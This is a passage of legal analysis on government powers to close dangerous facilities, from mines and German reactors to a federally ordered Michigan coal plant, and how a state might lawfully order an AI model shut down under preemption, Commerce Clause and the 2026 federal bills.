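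The case took nine weeks from the request to the settlement, much longer than the minutes Daniels had predicted for factories. The comparison is a little unfair because the government had asked for a preliminary injunction rather than a temporary restraining order, and because its inspectors could still evacuate any part of the mine that became imminently dangerous during the case.

### Whether the evidence supports the order

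The Supreme Court explained what makes an agency's decision arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety equipment. The agency has to look at the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence supports its decision. It loses if it ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot defend a hasty order with reasons they think of later. These requirements are harder to meet in an emergency, when the agency may have only a few days of inspection notes to support its decision.

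After a formal hearing, the usual test is whether the agency had "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion. An order can fail even this lenient test, as the D.C. Circuit's *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC* (2021) illustrates. After a miner became ill, an inspector ordered a diesel air compressor taken out of service. The government tested the compressor and found no evidence that it was to blame, but would not lift the order until the company submitted a plan for using the compressor, and then rejected the company's plan. The mine safety commission canceled the order for lack of substantial evidence. By then the government had ended the order, and the two sides disputed whether there was anything left to decide. If an operator complies with a short order, its challenge may come too late to help much.

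Judges are most reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would have no significant effect on the environment. An environmental group objected that nobody could know this, and a federal appeals court agreed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential". The agency had admitted its uncertainty and had balanced the optimistic assumption with cautious ones elsewhere.

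The deference that helped an agency expecting no harm in that case should equally help an agency that expects a disaster. Suppose a regulator closes a reactor because it predicts that cracks in a pipe will spread faster than the owner's engineers believe. If the regulator has explained its prediction sensibly, a judge should accept it even if the engineers' view is just as plausible. But in *Reserve Mining*, the government had to prove its case to judges who weighed the evidence themselves, and the plant stayed open because the danger from the fibers was uncertain. Scientific uncertainty is much less of an obstacle to closure when Congress has given the decision to an agency.

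Courts' deference to agencies has limits, even on technical subjects. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one objection properly. The majority faulted the agency's explanation without claiming to know more about air pollution than the agency did.

Since *Loper Bright*, how far a court defers to an agency may depend largely on whether the dispute is about evidence or about the meaning of a statute. For example, a law might let an agency close a chemical plant that poses an "imminent hazard", and the agency might expect a storage tank there to fail within two years. A judge should defer to that scientific prediction but decides independently whether two years is "imminent", because that is a legal question. Operators therefore have good reason to present their disagreements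 with an agency as legal ones, and they will often be able to when the statute is vague.

### Compensation and the wartime gold mines

An owner who accepts that a closure was lawful can still seek compensation for it. American courts have usually rejected these claims when the government closed a business without taking it over.

The leading example is an order that closed gold mines for reasons other than safety. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, ordered gold mines it considered nonessential to shut down within 60 days, but exempted small mines. The country was short of copper and experienced miners, and the board hoped that gold miners would move to copper mines. The order lasted until June 30, 1945. Six owners later won a ruling that the government owed them compensation, and the government estimated that it might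 have to pay $30 million to $60 million.

In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing to the owners of mines that a federal board had ordered closed during wartime. The government had not occupied or used the mines, or made the owners sell their equipment. The owners argued that the order was arbitrary. The Court acknowledged that disappointingly few miners had moved to mining the metals the country needed, but it found that the board had considered the matter carefully and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful wartime regulation. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which the government had to pay after taking over a coal mine to avert a strike.

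In his dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan II treated the distinction as a technicality and objected to making compensation depend on whether the government had ceremonially planted a flag at the mine. He had a point, since an idle mine earns its owner nothing whether or not the government has taken possession of it. The majority's rule also makes it cheaper for the government to close a business than to take it over and run it.

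The mine owners may have sought the wrong remedy. The Court noted that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, not compensation, and nobody sued over the order until 1950, five years after it ended. The owners might have been able to get an injunction in 1942. Chief Judge Jones, who dissented from the lower court's award in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, conceded that no statute had authorized the clause requiring the mines to close. But he thought that other, valid clauses restricting the use of scarce materials would have closed them anyway.

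Later decisions have been somewhat more favorable to owners. Since 1978 courts have generally weighed how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a rule that leaves land with no economic value is a taking, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. That exception is a serious problem for the owner of a dangerous plant, because nobody has a right to maintain a nuisance. It is also hard to prove that a temporary closure is a taking. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

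### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

German courts reviewed similar closures and reached different conclusions about hearings and money. Days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the German government had the country's oldest reactors shut down for three months of safety checks. In the state of Hesse, the environment ministry sent the order to RWE, which owned the Biblis plant, without first asking for the company's views.

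RWE sued, and in February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court held that the order was unlawful because the ministry had not heard the company first and had not properly shown that the legal conditions for a closure existed. A federal court refused to allow an appeal that December. American judges accept closure without a hearing in a real emergency, but Hesse might have struggled to convince them too, because Biblis had been running since the 1970s and the accident in Japan had not changed anything at the plant itself.

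RWE's victory did not restart the reactor. In the summer of 2011, the German parliament had passed a law that immediately ended eight reactors' right to operate and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022. Less than a year earlier, parliament had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. RWE and two other utilities, E.ON and Vattenfall, challenged the new law as a violation of their property rights.

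The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the 2011 law. The judges held that parliament was free to change its mind about nuclear power after Fukushima, even without new evidence that German reactors were unsafe. They also held that the closures were not an expropriation, since the state had not acquired anything from the companies. The American gold-mine owners had lost on much the same distinction. But German law also bars the state from placing an unreasonable burden on an owner whose property it regulates, and the judges found that the 2011 law did so in two ways. It prevented RWE and Vattenfall from producing all the electricity that a 2002 law had promised them before their plants closed. It also did not compensate the companies for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

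The judges gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to fix these defects. Parliament passed an amendment that summer, but it never took effect, and in September 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled that parliament still had to act. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE received €880 million, and EnBW and E.ON shared the rest. Vattenfall also dropped an international arbitration claim against Germany.

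Companies that had not challenged the three-month order at the time were less successful in recovering the losses it caused. E.ON sought about €380 million, but a court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016 because the company could have sued in 2011 and did not. The gold-mine owners had also waited until an order ended before going to court.

The argument for the German approach is that compensation makes officials consider costs that would otherwise fall on the owner, and that an owner who expects to be paid has less reason to fight the closure itself. The objection is that a government facing a bill of billions may leave a dangerous plant open. The German payments compensated the companies for relying on legal promises that the government broke, not for the full value of the reactors. The dispute over money lasted ten years, and the eight reactors that lost their right to operate in 2011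 stayed shut throughout.

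## Federal orders to keep a facility running

The federal government sometimes wants a facility to stay open when a state, a regulator or the owner wants it closed. It can back the operator in court, as it did for Enbridge, or order the facility to keep running. A state may also find it hard to close a facility that does federal work, even without a federal order to keep it open.

### The Campbell coal plant

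J.H. Campbell is a 1,407-megawatt coal plant in West Olive, Michigan. In 2021 its owner, Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant on May 31, 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Michigan's utility regulator and the regional grid operator both approved the plan. They found that replacement sources would more than make up for the lost power, at lower prices and with less pollution. On May 23, eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to keep running for 90 days.

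Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It lets the energy secretary require temporary connections between facilities, as well as the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. The secretary can do this without a request from anyone, either during a war or after determining that an emergency exists. The emergency can come from a sudden rise in demand, from a shortage of electricity, generating plants, power lines, fuel or water, or from "other causes".

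The 90-day limit is weak because the secretary can renew an order every 90 days for as long as the secretary considers it necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), Congress added the limit in 2015, and it covers only orders that may conflict with environmental rules. Such an order in effect waives federal, state and local environmental law, but only for the hours needed to meet the emergency.

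Wright has renewed the Campbell order six times without a gap. The seventh order runs from November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026). By then the orders will have covered 630 days, the same as the longest earlier case the Congressional Research Service found in the department's records since 2000. In that case, two coal units in Virginia kept running from 2017 to 2019 while a new power line was being built. That order was issued on request, but the Midwest's grid operator does not appear to have requested the one for Campbell. Wright has since issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida.

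Wright says that keeping coal plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". Environmental groups reply that no evidence shows Campbell was ever needed to avoid a grid emergency (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*).

Estimates of the cost differ widely. Keeping Campbell open had cost about $259 million by September 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (Walton, 2026) reports that by mid-November the owner put its spending at more than $300 million. But in May the owner's lawyer had told the appeals court that the net cost so far was $43 million, according to Inside Climate News. Income from the electricity the plant sold probably explains much of the gap.

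Consumers Energy has not tried to overturn the orders. It joined the court case to protect its right to recover the costs from electricity customers, and federal regulators are still considering how to divide those costs. An owner that expects others to pay has little reason to fight an order to keep a facility open, even if it had planned to close it.

### The states' challenge

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order. A challenger must ask the department to reconsider before going to court, and must repeat the process each time the order is renewed. By August 2026, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, had filed five requests for reconsideration and four court petitions, according to News From The States. Her challenge to the fifth order ran to more than 90 pages and included a request for a stay (Nessel, 2026).

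The department's best argument rested on the statute, which lists a shortage of generating facilities as one cause of an emergency. According to Utility Dive, the department argued in its brief that this wording expressly covered its order. A shortage that builds over several years may also be hard to fix at the last minute, because an owner that has retired a plant may be unable to restart it. In July 2025, the department projected that demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with about half of the growth coming from data centers.

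On September 11, 2026, a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the department. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that an emergency exists only when a supply shortfall could do serious harm and the department, rather than the states, has to act at once. She relied partly on the order of the statute's provisions. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan together, and section 202(b) lets them ask federal regulators to order a connection. Congress put the secretary's emergency power after both, which suggested to her that it was close to a last resort. States have also decided for almost a century which power plants to build and close.

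Pillard's reading leaves the department less room to act early, but it matches the department's past position. In its 1981 rules, the department allowed utilities to seek emergency help with an unexpected shortage but expected each to "solve long-term problems itself". Campbell's retirement had been public for four years, and the regulators responsible for reliability had examined it.

The plant is still running. The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 13, while that request was pending, Wright issued the seventh order. Daly said this defied the court. Whether it did is less clear, because the judges had set aside only the first order, and an appeals court's ruling does not normally take effect while a timely rehearing request is pending. But the later orders rest on much the same claim of an emergency, so they will be hard to defend if the ruling stands.

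The states won more than a year after the first order had expired. The delay helped the federal government, which could replace each 90-day order long before a court had ruled on it, whereas in most disputes over closure orders delay helps an owner that wants to keep operating. A bill in the Senate would let the department delay a retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency.

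### The meatpacking order

In spring 2020, COVID-19 spread quickly through American meatpacking plants, where people worked close together. Some companies closed plants themselves, and some health officials ordered closures. Officials in Colorado, for example, closed a large beef plant in Greeley on April 10.

On April 28 President Trump signed Executive Order 13917 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, which now includes preparing for emergencies. He found that meat and poultry met the Act's conditions for controlling a civilian market. He delegated his powers over them to the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, and told him to take "all appropriate action" to keep processors operating in line with federal health guidance. Trump did not directly order any company to do anything, although news reports widely described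 the executive order as an order to keep the plants open.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill certain orders before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president may use either power only when necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the market. Another section protects a company from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under the Act.

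Labor Department officials said the same day that state and local authorities could not rely on the federal guidance to close a plant. Perdue wrote to governors and companies urging plants to reopen, and warned that he might use the Act if necessary. But he never ordered a particular plant to run. Many plants reopened in May. The political pressure probably discouraged some health officials from acting.

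In August 2020, after eight workers had died, the health department in Merced County, California, ordered Foster Farms to close the main building of its poultry complex in Livingston. The company obtained a short delay, then closed the building for about a week in September. Foster Farms had no federal order that conflicted with the county's, so it had no strong preemption defense.

The meatpacking order came before the appeals courts through lawsuits that workers' families filed against Tyson Foods in state court. Tyson moved the cases to federal court using a statute that protects people acting under a federal officer. It argued that the federal government had enlisted it to feed the country and that the Defense Production Act preempted the families' claims.

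In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), a case about deaths at a pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, the Eighth Circuit sent the claims back to state court. It reasoned that the workers had caught the virus before Trump signed the order, and that calling an industry critical did not mean Tyson was acting on the government's behalf. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), about plants in Texas, the Fifth Circuit found that the company had received "at most, strong encouragement" and had never been ordered to stay open.

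Both courts decided only that state judges should hear the cases, not whether an order under the Act could preempt state law. Their reasoning still weakens a preemption defense, since a company that was free to close cannot easily argue that federal law forced it to stay open. If Perdue had ordered Tyson to run the Waterloo plant and Iowa had then ordered it closed, Tyson would have had a much better argument, because it could not have obeyed both orders.

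### Facilities that do the federal government's work

Intergovernmental immunity limits state control over federal activities, but it did not stop Hawaii from acting at Red Hill because Congress had waived it for underground tanks. The immunity protects contractors less, since a state can usually apply its ordinary laws to a company that sells to the government. In 1990, for instance, the Supreme Court let North Dakota require special labels on liquor that distillers sold to military bases, even though this could raise the military's costs.

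A state cannot use its law to take over a federal decision. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court overturned a fine that Arkansas had imposed on a contractor for working on an Air Force base without a state license. The federal government had already judged the contractor fit for the job, and the licensing rule would have given Arkansas a "virtual power of review" over that judgment.

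That case became important after California passed a law in 2019 to phase out privately run detention facilities. The state said it wanted to protect detainees from harm. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains immigrants, depended almost entirely on private facilities in California. The GEO Group, which ran several of them, sued, and so did the federal government.

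In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled eight to three that the law was probably unconstitutional as applied to ICE's facilities. California's ban applied to private companies, but the majority looked at its effect on ICE, which would have had to abandon its chosen way of detaining people in the state. The dissenters objected that ICE could still run its own facilities, and that states have long been able to regulate contractors even when this makes federal work more expensive. They had a point, since it is hard to draw the line between raising the government's costs and controlling its work, but the majority thought that closing nearly all of an agency's facilities in a state went well past that line.

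New Jersey tried to avoid the problem by regulating contracts instead of buildings. In 2021 it barred public bodies and private companies from making, renewing or extending agreements to detain immigrants. CoreCivic sued; its contract for a detention center in Elizabeth was due to expire on August 31, 2023. A federal judge ruled for the company two days before the contract was due to expire, and the Third Circuit upheld the ruling, two to one, in July 2025. Judge Stephanos Bibas reasoned that a state cannot regulate private parties in a way that severely undercuts a federal function. Only the federal government buys immigration detention, so the ban on selling it in effect barred the government from buying it. Judge Thomas Ambro dissented because he thought New Jersey had regulated private companies and not the government.

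Illinois had more success with a narrower law that barred its counties from holding immigrants for ICE. The Seventh Circuit upheld it in 2022 because counties are part of the state, which may decide what they do. A state can therefore refuse to provide a facility for federal use more easily than it can close a private one.

### What these powers would need to reach a data center or an AI model

| Source of protection | What it requires | Data center | Model used by federal agencies |
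|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | A war, or an electricity emergency that the energy secretary must act on at once | Covers its generators, not its computing | Not covered |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need and a binding order; further findings to control a civilian market | Probably covered as a facility | Probably covered if the order is for a service |
| Intergovernmental immunity | Federal work that a state law regulates directly, discriminates against or takes control of | Covered for its federal work | Covered for federal use |

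In January 2026 the Energy Department used section 202(c) to let the Texas grid operator direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). It gave the mid-Atlantic grid operator similar permission in May. But the statute concerns electricity, and a state that closed a data center would reduce demand for it, so the secretary would struggle to describe the closure as a shortage. Section 202(c) is more useful for keeping open a power plant that supplies data centers.

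The Defense Production Act fits better because it covers services and facilities as well as materials. An official could order a developer to provide computing or access to a model for a defense purpose, and a state shutdown order that made compliance impossible would probably be preempted. A presidential statement that AI is essential would not be enough, as Tyson found. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

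Immunity applies even without a federal order, but it protects only the contractor's federal work. California's law failed because of its effect on a federal agency, so a state might order a developer to withdraw a model from the public while exempting federal agencies. That would help if the danger came from public access, but not if it came from running the model at all. An agency that could easily switch to another model would also have a weaker claim than ICE, which had few other places in California to hold people.

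## A state order to shut down an AI system

A state official trying to shut down an AI model in December 2026 would start in a stronger legal position than Vermont or Michigan did. Both states lost because of federal statutes, and Congress has passed no similar statute for AI. The official could still lose, because a developer can serve the whole country from a few data centers, and the Constitution limits how far one state can control business in other states.

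### What a developer could argue without a federal AI statute

No federal agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and no federal law bars states from regulating the safety of AI models, as one does for interstate pipelines, so a developer has no express preemption argument. A field preemption argument would also be weak, because there is little federal regulation of AI. A judge would have little reason to apply the purpose test from the nuclear cases, so officials could say openly that they think the model is dangerous.

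Conflict preemption would help a developer if a binding Defense Production Act order required it to supply the model. Without such an order, federal law does not require a developer to keep a model running, though intergovernmental immunity might protect a federal agency's own use of the model.

The official may have more trouble with state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says these laws make companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that Illinois also requires outside audits. None of these requirements gives an official the power to stop a model. An official would probably have to rely on a general statute about emergencies, public nuisances or consumer protection, and the developer could object in state court that the legislature never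 meant the statute to reach that far. The Navy's lawyers made much the same objection to Hawaii's order at Red Hill.

### Why Executive Order 14365 does not preempt state law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and describes 50 different state regimes as a problem. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy.

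The president's executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law or shutdown order. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president's policy is none of these. An executive order can override state law if Congress has given the president power over the subject, but this one cites no statute that lets a president set aside state AI laws. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

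The order's own text suggests that it does not preempt state law. One section requires the president's advisers to prepare legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, which would be unnecessary if the order already did so. Under another section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the federal government, so a developer could not use it to make the Justice Department sue a state.

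The federal order relies instead on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with listed laws lose access to some federal broadband grants "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies must also consider whether to withhold other discretionary grants from states that will not promise to stop enforcing such laws. A governor might lift a shutdown order to keep the money, but the threat of losing it would not make the shutdown order invalid.

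The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that could preempt state law. An agency's regulation can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject, and since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves whether Congress did. The order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its statute, which forbids deceptive business practices, overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

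On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted two to zero to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would apply poorly to a shutdown order, because an order to switch off a model doesn't require the developer to deceive anyone.

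A developer might also use the foreign affairs argument that succeeded in the Line 5 case, citing the executive order's statement that the United States is in a race with adversaries. But the judge in that case could point to a specific dispute with Canada, a treaty and formal statements from both governments. A general wish to win a technological race is much weaker evidence that one state's order interferes with diplomacy.

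### The preemption bills of 2026

Only Congress could give developers the kind of defense that Enbridge had. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last three years.

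The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, said states could still regulate what happens at or after deployment and apply general laws such as those on product liability and civil rights. On that description, a state could not halt a training run but could order a released model taken out of use.

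Bullock doubts that courts would apply this distinction so neatly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect rather than its stated subject. He cites a 2012 case about California's ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Similarly, if a developer could satisfy a state's order only by retraining its model, a court might treat the order as regulating development even though the model was already on sale.

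Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption made it harmful overall. He argued that a state government has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to supervise AI developers. But states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he worried that the draft would block stronger laws that states might pass over the next three years as the risks grew.

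The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced a new bill in July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model's escape from its developer's control. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Unlike the June clause, it has no expiry date.

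Senate negotiators had their own draft bill by September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the federal government block a model's release and would override state AI laws.

No preemption bill had become law by the end of November. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control. Trahan has proposed a different approach, which Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption". It would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. The Clean Air Act works similarly, and it left Illinois free to shut the Sterigenics plant.

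Preemption is easier to justify for rules than for shutdown orders. Fifty sets of disclosure rules cost developers money and may add little safety. A state regulator who stops a dangerous model is responding to one emergency, and if Congress took that power from the states without giving it to a federal agency, nobody would have it. Justice Gorsuch raised a similar concern about uranium mining in Virginia. But a state that could switch off a model nationally would be deciding for people who never elected its officials.

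### The first lawsuits

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states had continued to pass AI laws six months after Trump signed the executive order. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged several of these laws, and the Justice Department has supported the company in two cases.

The executive order singled out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, because of its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. In April 2026 the parties asked for a pause and got one. On May 14, before any court had ruled on whether the act was lawful, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped much of the act and relied mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

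The case may be a warning to a state that issues a shutdown order, though it was not a victory for preemption. In earlier disputes, the owner usually ran out of money or patience first. A state facing both a rich developer and the Justice Department may decide that its order is not worth defending.

xAI did less well in California. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that this would force it to give away trade secrets, and it also made a free-speech claim. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, so the company had to comply or risk penalties while the case went on. The ruling was not a final judgment, and a disclosure law costs a developer far less than a shutdown. But it does show that a developer cannot count on a quick injunction against a state AI law.

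Congress could give xAI the relief from AB 2013 that the judge refused. Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws that the June draft would preempt. The July bill would probably leave most of the law in force, because the bill's disclosure clause covers only information relevant to catastrophic risks.

xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people. The Justice Department had filed in support of the company by August 20, and a federal judge was considering whether to issue an injunction, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

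### How far one state's order can reach

Without a federal preemption statute, a developer's best structural argument is that the shutdown order violates the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade. Entergy also invoked the clause against Vermont. The executive order makes the same argument about some state AI laws, which it says "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

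The Supreme Court weakened the argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. They did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers.

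All nine justices rejected that rule. Gorsuch explained that in the older cases the producers relied on, states had tried to favor their own businesses or consumers. Many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere, and a company that sells in a state must normally follow that state's rules on what it sells.

The producers also argued that the ban failed a 1970 balancing test because its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its benefits to California. They lost this argument five to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Some justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, while others thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Six justices accepted that courts can apply the test in some cases. A developer could therefore use it, but a state trying to prevent deaths among its residents would have a stronger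 interest than California did.

How these rules apply to a shutdown order depends on what the state tells the developer to do. An order to stop serving users in the state looks much like California's pork ban. The developer may object that it runs a single model for everyone, but it can refuse accounts and block connections from one state, even if some users get around the block. An order to shut down servers or stop serving people in another state is much harder to defend. Gorsuch distinguished the pork ban from an Illinois law on corporate takeovers, which several justices had objected to in a 1982 case because it directly governed deals with no connection to Illinois.

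An order that blocks only users in the state is the most likely to survive in court, but it may do the least good. If the danger is that somebody will use the model to make a biological weapon, a state with 6 percent of the country's population would still leave 94 percent of the country's potential attackers with access, assuming they are spread evenly. The state's residents could still catch the disease. A local block works much better against harms that depend on local use, such as a chatbot encouraging teenagers in the state to hurt themselves.

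The state where a developer keeps its servers has more control, because an order to turn them off would regulate conduct inside that state. The state could also act through electricity, building or environmental permits. In the executive order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. But a developer with servers in several states could move the work to another state.

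### California's orders against driverless cars

States have already restricted driverless cars, which are a kind of AI system. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without a human driver, effective immediately. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

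Cruise did not challenge the suspension in court. Two days after the suspension, it also stopped running driverless cars in the rest of the country, which California had no power to require. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

On November 11, 2026, California issued a narrower order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. Waymo does not appear to have challenged the order in court.

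Both companies went further than California required, so an order that applies in only one state can have national effects. A company may not want to explain to customers in Arizona why it still offers them a product considered too dangerous for California. It may also need the state's goodwill, since it will have to ask the same regulator to lift the restriction.

The developer of a general AI model would have more reason to challenge a shutdown order than the driverless-car company did. California's regulators could stop the cars because state law required permits to run them, and states have always decided who may drive on their roads. Federal law prevents states from setting their own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, but in 2023 no federal standard covered how well software drives. A language model needs no state permit and can serve people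 in a state from outside it. The car orders are therefore good evidence that a state can stop an AI system it licenses, but weaker evidence for unlicensed systems.

### One order under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer based in California runs a model from data centers in Texas. Attackers use the model to break into the control systems of several water utilities in Ohio. A hypothetical Ohio statute lets a safety agency stop any business activity that threatens residents' lives. The agency orders the developer to stop serving the model in Ohio until an independent auditor certifies it as safe, and to stop training its successor in Texas.

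Under present law, the developer can bring an *Ex parte Young* action in federal court against the head of the agency, but it has little basis for arguing preemption. It would have to challenge the Ohio ban under the Commerce Clause, where *Ross* favors the state, or on free speech grounds. The audit requirement should survive along with the ban, since it only sets the condition for lifting the ban. The order to stop training is the weakest part, because it governs work in Texas on a model that nobody in Ohio has yet used.

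The developer would also have to persuade a judge to suspend the order during the case. It could argue that it would never recover its lost Ohio revenue, but unlike the owner of a closed plant, it would still be earning money everywhere else. The balance of hardships would therefore favor the developer less, and the attacks on the utilities give the state evidence of harm that has already happened.

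If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form before the attacks, the ban on serving the model in Ohio and the order to stop training would not obviously fall into any of the three preempted areas, because neither requires a disclosure, audit or report. The order to stop training would still be vulnerable under the Commerce Clause. The audit requirement would probably fail, because the bill expressly preempts any requirement that a developer obtain certification as a condition of releasing a model.

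| Part of Ohio's order | Present law | July bill | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop serving the model in Ohio | Not preempted | Probably not preempted | Probably not preempted |
| Stop training its successor in Texas | Not preempted, but vulnerable under the Commerce Clause | Probably not preempted, but just as vulnerable | Probably preempted |
| Stay offline until an auditor certifies the model | Not preempted | Probably preempted | Unclear, especially if certification would require retraining |

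Under the July bill, Ohio could ban the model outright but, oddly, could not offer to lift the ban once an auditor approved the model. A cautious agency would therefore issue a harsher order without the audit condition, then perhaps discuss an audit with the developer in private.

Ohio could argue that the bill's savings clause protects the audit requirement. The clause preserves "generally applicable laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements" that do not target AI developers. The Ohio statute is general because it covers any dangerous business, but the agency's order names one AI developer, and the clause applies to orders as well as laws. Michigan had a similar problem with Line 5 when it used a general doctrine about public waters to issue an order about a pipeline. A judge who looked at the order instead of the statute behind it would probably rule for the developer.

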